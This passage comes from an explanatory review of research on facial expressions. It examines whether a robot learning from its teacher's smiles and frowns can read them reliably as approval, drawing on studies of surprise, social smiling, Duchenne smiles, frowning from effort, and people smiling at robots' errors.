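Other pleasant feelings moved the face much less. In one experiment, people looked at photographs and rated how pleasant each one was, while electrodes measured activity in the muscle that raises the lip corners. The correlation between rating and muscle activity averaged .36 for women and .04 for men. In another experiment, it was about .30 for both sexes together, and it fell to about .20 for sounds and .10 for words. The mild satisfaction of seeing a plate go into the right slot seems closer to these feelings than to amusement. If so, a teacher would smile less reliably when the robot does the task correctly than when it does something funny.

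Ekman would attribute these missing expressions to weak or hidden feelings, and weak feelings may explain some cases. But Reisenzein and colleagues note that some experimenters provoked fairly strong emotions and still saw little expression, whereas even moderately funny material reliably makes people smile. In direct tests, stronger feelings produced a closer match between feeling and face for amusement, but not for surprise or sadness.

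People can hide their feelings. Dawel and colleagues describe neurological patients who can smile on request but not in response to something pleasant, and others with the opposite problem. This suggests that deliberate and spontaneous expressions depend on partly separate pathways in the nervous system, and that most people's faces reflect a combination of the two. But if hiding were the main reason faces don't match feelings, they should match much better when people are alone, and except in amusement they usually don't. People also tend to smile and laugh more at funny things in company, especially with a friend. Someone alone in a laboratory may still suspect a camera, so these results do not rule out hiding.

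Reisenzein and colleagues suggest that a feeling may need some further condition to show on the face, even when the person isn't controlling their expression. They call this condition factor X and think it might differ between emotions. At the time of their review, researchers had looked for it only in surprise and had not found it.

### The surprised face that people think they make

Surprise should be easy to study. Experimenters can choose when to cause it, and they don't have to rely only on self-reports to detect it, because an unexpected event interrupts whatever people are doing. *Evidence for Strong Dissociation Between Emotion and Facial Displays* (Reisenzein, Bördgen and colleagues, 2006) reports eight experiments that used these advantages.

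In the first experiment, 60 students saw two words on a screen and pressed a mouse button to show whether a dot had appeared above or below them. After many similar trials, the display suddenly changed. The researchers timed the next button press to see whether the change had slowed the students down, and asked them how surprised they had been. In later experiments, the researchers varied how surprising, long and complex the event was, and whether other people were present.

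These measures indicated that most participants were surprised. Yet only 4 to 25% of them, depending on the experiment, showed any part of the expected face, usually just raised eyebrows. None showed the full combination of raised brows, wide eyes and open mouth. Forehead electrodes detected hardly any additional brow movement, so the low rates were not due to the cameras missing faint expressions. Even so, most participants believed they had looked very surprised.

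Anyone who built a table of faces by asking people what faces they make would learn what people believe about faces, which can be quite different from what their own faces do. This difference would also cause problems when the robot is in use, since a teacher might be sure she had given it an obvious reaction when its camera had recorded a blank face.

The same mistake might help explain why people agree so well about photographs. Reisenzein and colleagues suggest that observers know what an ideal case of an emotion looks like, with every component present, and that such cases may be rare in everyday life. That would reconcile the high agreement in Ekman's studies with the blank faces in the laboratory, but it would not explain where the shared ideal came from.

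An earlier experiment with children hints that the situation matters. When the buzzer of a clock hidden behind an object went off, about half the children raised their eyebrows, compared with about 5% when they could see the clock. Perhaps raising the eyebrows helps people search for something. But when researchers later tested adults, the need to look around quickly did not turn out to be the missing condition for raised eyebrows.

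### Twenty-two pleasant feelings

Approval might produce pride, relief or gratitude instead of amusement, and until recently there was little evidence about the spontaneous expressions of these feelings. Manokara and colleagues recorded them in 163 Dutch speakers aged 18 to 34. Each participant sat alone in front of a camera and described times in their life when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. They then watched the recordings and chose the two to five seconds in which they thought they had expressed each emotion most intensely. The researchers used FaceReader, a commercial program, to code the facial movements in the resulting 3,541 clips, and tested whether each movement was more common in one emotion than across the whole set.

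For eight of the emotions, including amusement, elation, triumph and tenderness, smiling was more common than it was overall. Nine others had a different distinguishing movement, such as raised eyebrows for hope or a raised chin for determination. The remaining five, including admiration and awe, had no distinguishing movement. Pride and relief, which an owner might well feel when the robot finishes the dishes, had no distinctive smile.

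The study compares rates of smiling, and does not show that proud or relieved people do not smile. Participants raised their lip corners in 89% of the amusement clips, 21% more often than across the whole set, which implies a rate of about 74% for all the clips. Smiling was therefore common overall and only modestly more frequent in amusement. Manokara and colleagues describe their effects as small.

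The 74% is also far higher than the figures in the meta-analysis, but the two aren't comparable, because Manokara's participants were telling stories and had picked out their own most expressive moments. A robot would have to interpret the less expressive moments too. The study included no unpleasant emotions, so it can't show how well a smile distinguishes pleasure from displeasure. The researchers expect that the differences between pleasant and unpleasant emotions would be larger.

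To check the software, a certified coder spent about 200 hours scoring 264 of the clips by hand. The researchers then gave FaceReader a score for each facial movement, with lower scores when it missed the movement or reported it wrongly. Only 10 of the 25 movements passed. Raised lip corners and raised cheeks did, but the lowered brows of a frown did not. Some of the disagreements may have been the coder's mistakes, since only one person scored the clips. Still, a team that plans to punish a robot whenever its teacher frowns should first check that its software can detect frowns in people who are talking normally.

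### Is pleasantness easier to read than a named emotion?

Rather than tell pride from relief, a robot may only need to know whether its teacher feels good or bad, which on Russell's theory is most of what a face can show. Programs such as FaceReader therefore also estimate valence directly, on a scale from very negative to very positive.

*Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* (Shepelenko, Kosonogov and Shestakova, 2026) compared such estimates with people's own reports. In the study, 88 people viewed 32 photographs of dogs, some visibly ill, for six seconds each. After each photograph, the participant decided how much money to donate, and FaceReader analysed the video of their face. Participants later saw the photographs again and rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt.

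Of these participants, 43 had electrodes on their faces, over the muscles that raise the lip corners and lower the brows. The software's valence scores correlated with self-reports at .46 in this group and .87 in the group of 45 without electrodes. The two groups reported similar feelings and donated similar amounts, so the researchers think the electrodes obstructed the software's view. That is plausible, but a few people in the electrode group also had glasses or short beards, while nobody in the other group did, and the software sampled the electrode group's video half as often. In a kitchen, glasses, a beard or a coffee mug might also obstruct the software's view.

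The .87 is much higher than the meta-analysis's .30, but it is a correlation between group averages and does not mean that the software could judge one person's feelings from one look at her face. For each photograph, Shepelenko and colleagues averaged the software's scores over everyone in the group, did the same with the self-reports, and then correlated the two sets of 32 averages. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to each person, such as an itch, a habitual half-smile or a passing thought.

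A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a single person's score correlates at r with how pleasant a photograph really is, and that the errors of different people are independent. The average of n people's scores then correlates with pleasantness at

1 / √(1 + (1/r² − 1)/n).

With r = .25 and n = 45, this comes to about .87. A signal that is weak in each person could therefore have produced the strong result, though the correlation for a single face might be higher or lower than .25. A company can average over viewers in this way to learn which of its advertisements people enjoy. A robot with one owner would have to average over many occasions instead, which would work only if it repeated the same action and her opinion of it stayed the same.

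The study offers robot designers one useful technique. The researchers subtracted the software's reading in the second before each photograph appeared, to measure the change in the face rather than its resting appearance. Without this step, the correlation in the group without electrodes dropped from .87 to .71. A robot could similarly compare its owner's face after an action with her face just before it, provided that she had not anticipated the result.

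The same group also rated named emotions. The software's happiness score matched the self-reports as well as its valence score did, at .87. Its anger and sadness scores matched less well than either, at .60 and .55.

Electrode recordings from the brow muscle also track how pleasant or unpleasant people feel better than they track particular emotions. In the experiments that Reisenzein and colleagues reviewed, activity in this muscle correlated within a person at about .29 to .40 with how unpleasant people found photographs. It correlated less with particular emotions when people imagined a scene: .24 for sadness, .19 for anger and .11 for fear. This may be because pictures provoke stronger reactions than imagination does. But lowered brows were also the most frequent of the expected movements in all three emotions, so they can't do much to distinguish them. Reisenzein and colleagues think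 people may lower their brows because of something the emotions share, perhaps an unpleasant feeling, a blocked goal or mental effort. If the cause is mental effort, a frown would not show that the teacher feels bad.

Within a person, smiling correlates with amusement at .56 to .73, but with the pleasantness of photographs at only .04 to .36. A robot that treats smiles as a measure of pleasure will therefore be most accurate when its owner is amused.

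## Why do people smile when they are not pleased and frown when they are not displeased?

Production studies test whether a feeling produces the expected expression, but a robot also has to cope with expressions that have other causes. If an owner smiles or frowns at random moments, the robot learns more slowly, but the errors tend to average out over many plates. Smiles and frowns are more harmful when they regularly follow something other than the quality of the work, such as eye contact, because the robot will learn to produce whatever precedes a smile and avoid whatever precedes a frown.

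### Smiling at friends

Bowling makes it unusually easy to separate the effects of pleasure and company on smiling, because bowlers face the pins when they see their score and turn to their friends a moment later. Kraut and Johnston (1979), in *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, observed bowlers over 1,793 balls. The bowlers often smiled while looking at or talking to other people, but not necessarily after knocking down all the pins. In a second study, of 166 balls, bowlers rarely smiled while facing the pins but often smiled when facing their friends. All About Psychology's popular summary, *The Psychology of Smiling*, gives the rates as 4% and 42%.

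Kraut and Johnston also watched 663 pedestrians. Conversation made smiling far more common among them, while good weather made only a small difference. Hockey fans fit this pattern less well, because across 3,726 observed faces they smiled both when they were socially involved and after events that favoured their team. In *Why Bowlers Smile*, Kraut later compared human smiles to the bared-teeth displays that other primates use to signal appeasement and affiliation.

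A good score is only a rough measure of happiness, since a bowler who expects a strike may feel little when she gets one. José-Miguel Fernández-Dols and María-Angeles Ruiz-Belda (1995) studied people who were almost certainly happy, 22 gold medallists at the 1992 Barcelona Olympics. During the award ceremonies, the winners smiled mostly while dealing with officials and the crowd, and much less while waiting behind the podium or standing for the anthem. Ekman could reply that a display rule calls for a solemn face during the anthem, but this explains less well why they smiled so little behind the podium.

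Bowlers and medallists had real people in front of them, but Fridlund (1991), in *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, asked whether people also smile more for a companion they only imagine. He showed 64 students a 13-minute tape of babies, a dog, sea otters and a comedy sketch. Sixteen came and watched alone. The others each brought a friend and either sat beside the friend, believed the friend was watching the same tape in another room, or believed the friend was down the hall taking psychological tests.

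Fridlund measured smiling by electromyography, with electrodes over the muscles that pull up the lip corners. Electrodes there also pick up activity in neighbouring muscles, so he chose a tape that was unlikely to provoke much except smiles. To keep the students from thinking about their faces, he told them the electrodes on their heads and faces recorded brain waves, and he added some dummy electrodes.

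Students who came alone, or who thought their friend was taking tests, smiled weakly. Those who thought their friend was watching the tape elsewhere smiled about as strongly as those with a friend beside them. Yet this group reported the lowest happiness, at 54 out of 100, compared with 58 for students who came alone and 65 for those sitting with a friend. These differences in happiness were small enough to be due to chance, and a student's happiness rating did not predict how much she smiled.

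When Fridlund described the experiment to 24 undergraduates and five graduate students who studied faces and emotion, both groups expected people to smile more the happier they were. They may have been partly right, because one happiness rating for 13 minutes of tape is a crude measure, and comparing students with one another can't show whether each student smiled more at the parts she enjoyed more. Still, the experiment shows that company, even imagined company, can change how much people smile without changing how happy they say they are.

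Ursula Hess, Rainer Banse and Arvid Kappas tested Fridlund's claim in *The Intensity of Facial Expression is Determined by Underlying Affective State and Social Situation* (1995). They varied how social the situation was, how strong the emotional material was, and how the participant was related to the audience, and found that both feeling and social situation affected the intensity of expressions. Gratch, Cheng and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Felt emotion and social context determine the intensity of smiles* (2013). Their participants played a competitive video game, and the researchers used deception to vary how the players felt.

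This mixed account also fits the hockey fans, and it is more plausible than the claim that smiles are purely social. But according to Fridlund, earlier experiments show that eye contact has an especially strong effect on the faces people make. If the robot turns its cameras towards its owner after each plate, she may smile because it seems to be looking at her, even if she doesn't believe it is a person. Fridlund's examples of imagined company include talking to houseplants and to errant golf balls. A robot that counts this smile as approval will learn to look at her more often, regardless of what it does with the plates.

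He also describes an earlier study in which people watched films of a monkey playing, a dog playing and the ocean. They gave the three films equal happiness ratings, but smiled substantially at the animals and hardly at all at the ocean. A correctly loaded dish rack is probably more like the ocean, in that it can please a teacher without making them smile.

### Reward, affiliation and dominance

If smiles serve social purposes, they might look different depending on the purpose. *Functional Smiles* (Rychlowska, Jack and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three kinds. A reward smile expresses pleasure and encourages whatever the other person has just done. An affiliative smile reassures people and helps create or keep a bond with them. A dominance smile asserts superiority. According to an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, someone who smiles this way treats the other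 person as harmless and unserious.

A robot looking for approval needs to distinguish reward smiles from other smiles. Its owner may give a guest an affiliative smile while the robot is chipping a bowl, or give the robot a dominance smile because it stacks bowls badly.

To find out what the three kinds of smile look like, Rychlowska and colleagues showed observers computer-animated faces that combined a smile with random other movements, and asked them to judge how well each face fitted each description. Reward smiles were symmetrical, with raised eyebrows. Affiliative smiles had pressed lips. Dominance smiles were lopsided, with a wrinkled nose and a raised upper lip. Both people and a statistical classifier could tell the three patterns apart.

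This is good evidence that observers have distinct ideas of these smiles. Like Ekman's photograph studies, though, it does not show how often a person who wants to reassure somebody actually presses her lips together. In a study that the SPSP article mentions, Jared Martin had people give stressful speeches while an observer responded with one of the three smiles. Dominance smiles provoked a stronger stress response than the others, so the differences seem to affect the person who sees them. But the researchers had selected smiles to match the categories, and an owner's smiles in her kitchen may mix the categories.

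The extra movements in affiliative and dominance smiles overlap with those that Scherer's appraisal model predicts for bad news, which are pressed lips when a goal is blocked and a raised upper lip when a standard is broken. A designer therefore has two separate, if tentative, reasons to have the robot treat a smile with either movement as doubtful evidence of approval. A program that checks only the lip corners would score all of these smiles at +1.

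### Smiling at the unexpected

People also smile when something surprises them, whether or not they like it. The best evidence comes from a ten-round game that 716 people played in pairs for lottery tickets. In each round, each player secretly chose to split or steal. If both split, each got five tickets, and if both stole, each got one. If only one stole, that player got ten tickets and the other got none. The players could see each other over a webcam but could not talk.

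In *Smiles Signal Surprise in a Social Dilemma*, Lei and Gratch (2019) used recordings of this game to compare how intensely players smiled with how unlikely each outcome was. They estimated the likelihoods from the game. For example, two players who had both split in one round nearly always split again in the next, so a steal was very unexpected. Smile intensity correlated with unexpectedness at .53, but not with whether the outcome was good or bad for the player. By this pattern, a player would smile more when a trusted partner suddenly took all ten tickets than when both collected their usual five.

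In *Emotion or expressivity?* (2020), Lei, Stefanov and Gratch applied a broader measure to the same recordings. They asked 274 online workers to rate how expressive players were in 1,000 short clips, and trained a program to predict the ratings from movements of the face, head and body. The program's expressivity scores correlated with unexpectedness at .76, higher than for smile intensity alone. However, eight of the program's ten most useful features described how the smile changed over time. The amount a face moved apparently tracked surprise best, and much of that movement was smiling.

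These correlations overstate how much a single smile reveals. In the same analysis, a correlation of .48 for posture was not statistically significant. It would have been significant with thousands of separate reactions, so the correlations must be based on averages for a small number of event types. Averaging makes a weak signal look strong, as it did with the photographs of dogs.

The players' partners were also watching them. Hoegen, Gratch and colleagues (2019), in *Signals of Emotion Regulation in a Social Dilemma*, point out that people know their expressions influence a partner and may control those expressions strategically. A player who split and got nothing because her partner stole may smile to hide her annoyance, or to coax the partner into splitting next time. If so, she smiles because the unexpected outcome made it more useful to send her partner a message.

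*Facial Expressions in Response to a Highly Surprising Event* (Schützwohl and Reisenzein, 2011) suggests that surprise can provoke smiles outside games. Sixty students listened to a Kafka story through headphones, one student at a time, while the experimenter and an assistant assembled a small room with bright green walls outside the laboratory door. Each student opened the door expecting a corridor and found the green room instead. It contained a red chair, which was either empty or occupied by a friend or a stranger who looked solemn and said nothing.

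The students rated their surprise at 8.1 out of 10 on average and said they were irritated and confused. Only three made the full surprised face. Smiles were far more common. Among the students who met a friend, 71% smiled, compared with 50% of those who found the room empty and 26% of those who met a stranger. A second coder of the same videos saw smiles in 70% of the students who found the room empty, so the effect of a friend is uncertain, but both coders found that a stranger reduced smiling. The students who found the room empty may also have been thinking of somebody, because they expected to find the experimenter outside the door.

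Surprise depends on how far an outcome is from what the teacher expected, whereas approval depends on whether the outcome was good. The two can coincide for a while. Suppose a robot places two plates in ten correctly in its first week. Correct placements are then surprising, so an owner who smiles at surprises will smile mostly at successes. A few months later the robot gets nine plates in ten right, and mistakes are surprising. She now smiles mostly at failures, although she has not changed her mind about where plates belong. If the robot still treats a smile as +1, it will start to learn the wrong behaviour once it is good at the job, and a test in the first week would not reveal the problem.

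### Does a Duchenne smile prove pleasure?

Basic emotion theorists can answer many of these findings by saying that people may smile out of politeness or surprise, but a smile of enjoyment also raises the cheeks. They argue that the cheek raise in this Duchenne smile (AU12 with AU6) should be difficult to fake because the muscle around the eye is hard to contract deliberately. Ekman and his co-workers reported in 1988 that, as they had predicted, Duchenne smiles were more common in real than in pretended enjoyment. *Emotional expressivity as a signal of cooperation* (Schug, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2010) cites several later studies in which Duchenne smiles accompanied reported pleasure and other smiles did not.

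Eva Krumhuber and Antony Manstead (2009) tested whether people can fake a Duchenne smile, in which the cheeks rise along with the corners of the mouth. Some participants smiled spontaneously at amusing material, while others posed a smile on request. Duchenne smiles were similarly common in both groups, so raised cheeks did not prove that a smile was spontaneous.

Jeffrey Girard and colleagues (2021) looked at a wider range of situations, analysing 751 smiles from 136 people doing tasks designed to provoke amusement, embarrassment, fear and physical pain. Raised cheeks gave some information about how much positive emotion people reported, but other features of the smile already gave that information, and how useful raised cheeks were depended heavily on the situation. One likely reason is that a strong pull on the lip corners pushes up the cheeks by itself, so a broad smile can look like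 a Duchenne smile whatever caused it.

If the cheeks are a poor guide, mouth movement might be a better one. In *The portrait of Dorian Gray*, Straulino, Scarpazza and colleagues (2025) stuck reflective markers on people's eyebrows and the corners of their mouths, and tracked the markers with six infrared cameras. In one experiment, 17 people watched comedy clips in which nobody smiled. In another, 25 people watched strangers laughing uncontrollably. Afterwards, everyone posed smiles while looking at a photograph of a happy face.

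| Movement of the lip corners | Spontaneous smiles | Posed smiles |
|---|---|---|
| Widening, comedy group | 5.5 mm | 8.2 mm |
| Widening, laughter group | 5.0 mm | 9.7 mm |
| Top speed, comedy group | 19 mm per second | 34 mm per second |
| Top speed, laughter group | 19 mm per second | 48 mm per second |

Posed smiles were wider and faster than spontaneous ones in both experiments, and spontaneous smiles were much the same whether comedy or other people's laughter had provoked them. A robot could use this difference, but it is probably smaller in everyday life. Someone who copies a photograph of a full smile is likely to make a big one, whereas a polite smile at a guest may be small and slow. Straulino and colleagues also compare averages and do not report how often a single smile could be classified correctly.

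They call the Duchenne marker unreliable on the basis of earlier studies, because their own tracking markers did not cover the skin around the eyes. They did find that the eyebrows were about half a millimetre further apart in posed smiles, and they suggest that people may have more deliberate control over the upper face than the anatomical argument assumes. That would help explain Krumhuber and Manstead's result, but a half-millimetre difference is weak evidence for it.

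Even a perfect test for real pleasure would not be a test for approval. Schug and colleagues mention Duchenne smiles in preschool children who had successfully betrayed a partner in a game, and genuine smiles in athletes who had just beaten an opponent. These people were presumably pleased with their own success. The dishwasher's owner might smile sincerely when the robot breaks a vase she has always hated, even if she does not approve of its breaking things.

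An owner may smile on purpose to instruct the robot, without feeling any pleasure. Software that discarded posed smiles as fake would miss some of the clearest approval the robot gets.

### What lowers the brows

In the laboratory, the muscle that lowers the brows and draws them together is a better guide to how good or bad a person feels than the cheek muscle used in smiling. Jeff Larsen, Catherine Norris and John Cacioppo (2003) recorded both muscles while people took in pictures, sounds and words that ranged from unpleasant to pleasant. Unpleasant material increased activity in the brow muscle and pleasant material reduced it. The cheek muscle became more active with pleasant feelings, but it did not become less active with unpleasant ones.

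Much of this effect is invisible to a camera. In Fridlund's experiment, brow activity was barely visible to an observer or not visible at all. A robot will detect only the larger contractions, which have many other causes.

One reason people frown when they are not displeased is effort. Anton van Boxtel and M. Jessurun (1993) measured facial muscles while people made a long series of quick choices, and found that brow activity gradually rose as they kept going. Helma de Morree and Samuele Marcora (2010) found a similar effect in physical work. During leg exercises, the frowning muscle was more active with heavier loads and with tired legs, and its activity rose with how hard people said the exercise felt.

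Effort can be unpleasant, so these frowns might still reflect displeasure. Craig Smith's experiment on imagined scenarios suggests they do, because his participants' brows responded more to obstacles than to the effort they expected to make. But imagining an effort takes little effort, so his result is weak evidence about people who are straining to see or think. Under either explanation, the robot can't assume that such a frown means disapproval, because a person can find it tiring to follow what a robot is doing without judging that the robot did it badly.

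Confusion is another common explanation for a frown, and Schützwohl and Reisenzein checked it in their green room experiment. About 20% of the students knitted their brows when they saw the room. These students reported somewhat less confusion and irritation than the others, the opposite of what the researchers had suspected. The correlations were modest, and they don't show that confusion never causes frowning. But they do show that a sensible guess about a frown can easily be wrong, even when the observer knows what the person was looking at.

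People also frown in bright light. Charles Darwin suggested that people lower their brows partly to shade their eyes. An owner who faces a window in the late afternoon may frown at every plate until the sun goes down. Squinting also tightens the muscle around the eye, which raises the cheeks. If she smiles politely while squinting, software may classify her expression as a Duchenne smile, a frown or both.

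### The teacher who watches closely

Teaching a robot involves several of these causes at once. The owner has to watch the robot's arm move, work out what the robot is trying to do and decide whether the result is acceptable. She will probably concentrate hardest when the robot is handling something fragile or attempting something new. If concentration lowers her brows, a fixed table will give the robot −1 at these moments.

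Suppose the robot's owner frowns in concentration at four out of ten glasses, however well the robot places them, and keeps a neutral face otherwise. If the system counts a frown as −1 and a neutral face as 0, a TAMER agent will learn to predict feedback of about −0.4 for putting a glass in the rack. It will predict 0 for leaving a glass on the counter if she doesn't notice. Because 0 is higher, the robot will stop loading glasses, even though the owner never disapproved of how it handled them.

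More data would not correct this, because her frowns really do follow the glasses. As the owner grows used to the robot, she will also watch it less and frown less, so its work will seem to have improved even if it has not.

Timing might help, because concentration usually begins before the outcome. A robot that subtracted a baseline, as Shepelenko and colleagues did, could check whether the teacher's brow relaxes once the glass settles in the rack, which may mean she is satisfied. Larsen, Norris and Cacioppo found that pleasant material reduced activity in the brow muscle, which gives this idea some support. A brow already lowered in concentration also has further to move, so the change might be visible. But her brow may also relax because she has stopped concentrating, which she will do whether the glass breaks or lands safely in the rack.

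## Why do people smile and laugh when a robot fails?

An owner may also smile because the robot has just done something wrong. If people often do this, a robot that counts smiles as approval will collect rewards for its mistakes.

Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, studied how people look when a web form frustrates them. They asked 27 graduate students at MIT to try out the form, supposedly to judge how easy it was to use. It rejected the date without having specified a format, and then rejected any autobiography shorter than 500 characters. A large timer ran in the middle of the screen, and the instructions included a made-up claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes. The form ended with a series of nearly illegible CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated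 programs, and rejected every answer. Each student then had to look into a camera and explain why they had been so slow.

Close to 90% of the students smiled during this part of the experiment, although they reported being very frustrated. In a separate experiment, Hoque and colleagues encouraged 15 employees of a large company to show their frustration while describing one of their most frustrating experiences to a cartoon character on a screen. Close to 90% of them did not smile. The students had just failed at something, while the employees were describing a memory, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the gap is very wide. Hoque and colleagues suggest that people don't smile when they act frustrated because they don't associate smiling with frustration.

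This is a problem for anyone planning to train a robot on acted expressions. The researchers tested several programs that sorted recordings of faces and voices into frustration, delight and neutral. The best result was 88% correct for acted recordings but only 48% for natural ones. Each program had learned from the same kind of recording it was tested on, so the natural expressions must have been harder to sort.

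### Telling a frustrated smile from a delighted one

The students also smiled while filling in the form, and again later when they watched a video of a baby laughing uncontrollably. Hoque and colleagues compared 20 frustrated smiles from the form with 14 delighted smiles from the video. The frustrated smiles lasted 7.5 seconds on average and the delighted ones 13.8. The delighted smiles were also stronger, averaging 76 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 47. The most useful single clue was how the strength of the smile changed over time. Some people's delight built up gradually to a peak, whereas some of the frustrated students began their complaint to the camera with a big smile and then hardly smiled again. One student smiled in much the same way in both states.

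Ten people who watched the 34 clips without sound recognised 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones. Nine of the ten misjudged one of the frustrated smiles. The best program classified 92% of the clips correctly, including all the frustrated smiles.

It is too early to conclude that software can tell a frustrated smile from a delighted one, because there were only 34 clips and every delighted smile was a response to the same video of a baby. The program may have learned to distinguish people watching that video from people typing, which would not help it in a kitchen. It also needed the whole smile, so a robot using the same method would have to wait several seconds before it could score its last action.

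### What people do when the coffee doesn't come

For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues left a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks. Anyone could order from a touch screen, alone or with friends, and no experimenter stood by. The researchers had programmed the robot to make occasional errors, such as starting without a capsule or leaving out the cup, and it also made some unplanned ones. Over 39 interactions, 49 people saw 43 errors and reacted visibly to 42 of them.

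The table shows some of the ways people reacted. The first column of figures gives the percentage of errors that drew each reaction. The second gives the percentage of interactions in which people did the same thing at some point when there was no error.

| Reaction | Errors (of 43) | Interactions, outside errors (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
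| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Shocked face | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |

People may well have smiled and laughed more per minute during the robot's errors, even though the percentages in the two columns seem to show no link. The columns cover different lengths of time, since an interaction lasted more than five minutes on average and the first reaction to an error lasted about nine seconds. People therefore had far more time to smile outside errors. Anyone who wants to turn these percentages into likelihood ratios must first account for this difference.

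It is also not obvious what should count as an error. *Should robots display what they hear?* (2025) points out that researchers usually decide this themselves, whether or not the participants saw anything wrong. In the hallway, some people thought the robot was making a mistake when it gripped a cup tightly, as Stiber and colleagues had designed it to. A smile at the tight grip would presumably fall in the second column, even though the person thought the robot had failed.

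### Smiles at a robot's dancing

A smaller study, *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016), allows a fairer comparison. In it, 11 people taught a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance, one limb at a time. The robot then performed what it had learned and asked whether it had danced correctly. The teacher had to answer "affirmative" or "negative", so the researchers had each teacher's judgement in words as well as their facial expressions.

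Teachers smiled about twice as often when they thought the robot had gone wrong, averaging 0.15 smiles for each limb it got wrong and 0.07 for each it got right. Nods showed the same pattern, at 0.13 and 0.07. Hayes and colleagues nevertheless write that smiles and nods were common when the robot was right, which fits poorly with their averages. Frowns, by which they mean lowered lip corners or tightly closed lips, averaged 0.53 for wrong limbs and 0.21 for right ones.

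A robot that earned +1 for every smile and ignored everything else would therefore have received about twice as much reward for dancing badly as for dancing well. Subtracting 1 for every frown would have taught it to prefer the correct moves, because the average reward would then have been −0.38 for moving the wrong limb and −0.14 for moving the correct one. But because both averages are negative, it might have stopped dancing altogether, like the robot that gave up loading glasses.

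With 11 teachers and so few smiles, one or two people could have produced the difference. Hayes and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample was so small. Some of the wrong performances were also longer, because one type of deliberate mistake added three extra moves. Still, nothing in their figures supports the usual assumption that a smile signals approval of what the robot did.

### More robots, and an actor in sunglasses

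People also smile at robots' errors in settings that don't involve coffee or dancing. In *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015) analysed 201 videos of people interacting with robots that tended bar, asked for directions in the street, assembled toys or learned to move objects. They found 578 error situations, in which people smiled 314 times, grimaced 124 times and laughed 98 times. According to a 2023 workshop report, *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, the team later annotated another 1,200 videos containing 600 error situations, and Giuliani summarised the work by saying that people often smile in these situations.

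The 2015 analysis covers far more errors than the hallway study, but it counted people's reactions only during errors. It shows that smiling at errors is common, so far as those counts go, but can't show whether smiling at successes is rarer. Its most useful comparisons are of how reactions varied with the kind of error and with who else was present.

Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025), in *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, asked 42 people to tell a "trainee robot", played by a professional actor in mirrored sunglasses, which basket to put each of 12 garments in. The actor deliberately got six garments wrong for 26 of the participants, usually by dropping them in the wrong basket, and made no deliberate errors for another group. The researchers counted 133 laughs in total and report that people laughed more often in response to errors.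 However, a person pretending to be a robot may be funny in a way that a machine is not, so the laughter is weaker evidence about robots than the participants' other behaviour.

### Amused, embarrassed or just polite?

Some robot errors are funny. One of the laundry actors threw a garment at a participant, who laughed and explained that they were not a basket. The error was both unexpected and amusing, and people tend to smile at either.

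People's reactions to different types of error fit this explanation, since dropping an object is closer to slapstick than repeating a question. Giuliani and colleagues distinguish technical failures, such as losing grip of an object, from violations of social norms, such as asking for a drink order the customer has already given. People smiled an average of 0.69 times per technical failure and 0.46 times per norm violation, and laughed 0.33 and 0.10 times respectively.

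One customer of the robot bartender smiled and laughed as it repeatedly asked his companion for an order. When the experimenter announced that the system had a fault, he stopped smiling at once, although the robot went on asking. Perhaps the repetition stopped being funny once he knew the dull reason for it. He may also have stopped because he was now watching the experimenter to find out what to do.

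Amusement is a weaker explanation for smiling at the web form, since its users reported frustration. They had more reason to be embarrassed, because the form had told them that nearly everybody else did better and they had to explain their failure on camera. Hoque and colleagues cite an earlier study in which preschool children gave more Duchenne smiles when they failed at a task than when they succeeded. In a pilot of the web form experiment, many people laughed with embarrassment when they first spoke to the camera. The researchers added a second warm-up question to help people get past this, so awkwardness about the camera probably doesn't account for all the later smiling.

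People who teach robots can be embarrassed too, because the robot's mistake may be their fault. Some of Barnard's participants laughed nervously, apologised to the actor and doubted their own instructions, even though the errors were deliberate. Four of Hayes's 11 teachers partly blamed the robot's failures on the way they had demonstrated the dance. An owner who thinks she has explained the dishwasher badly may smile at a misplaced plate for the same reason, and the robot would take her smile as praise. But embarrassment about teaching can't be the whole explanation, because the people in the hallway had only ordered coffee and still smiled at 60% of the errors.

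People in a laboratory may smile or laugh out of politeness, because they don't want to offend the people who built the robot. In the videos, people smiled 0.56 times per error when they could see the experimenter and 0.41 times when they could not. They laughed 0.22 times per error when they could see the experimenter and only 0.01 times when they could not. However, most of the situations with a hidden experimenter came from one study, in which people assembled toys alone with the robot, so the task or the lack of company might explain the difference instead. Politeness to a visible experimenter also doesn't explain the smiles in the hallway, or those of the students who faced the web form in an empty room. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the students may have been signalling their annoyance to an imagined audience, as Fridlund's work would predict.

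There is better evidence that people smile at errors to share them with companions. In the videos, groups smiled 0.71 times per error and laughed 0.30 times, while people on their own smiled 0.37 times and laughed 0.05 times. The coffee study does not give separate figures for smiling, but every member of a group reacted to the errors, while people on their own sometimes didn't. Groups also spoke about 69 sentences per interaction, compared with three for single users, and much of this was people trying to work out together what had gone wrong. Yet people who met the robot alone still smiled at it fairly often, so company seems to increase smiling without being its only cause.

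The remaining possibility is that people smile to hide frustration or to cope with it. Giuliani and colleagues favour frustration as the explanation for the smiles in their study, particularly those at technical failures. They rely on the web form experiment because they had no reports of how their own participants felt. But amusement would also produce extra smiling at technical failures. To tell frustration from amusement, researchers would have to ask people what they felt at each error, which none of these robot studies did. Namba and colleagues did ask their participants what they felt after each film clip.

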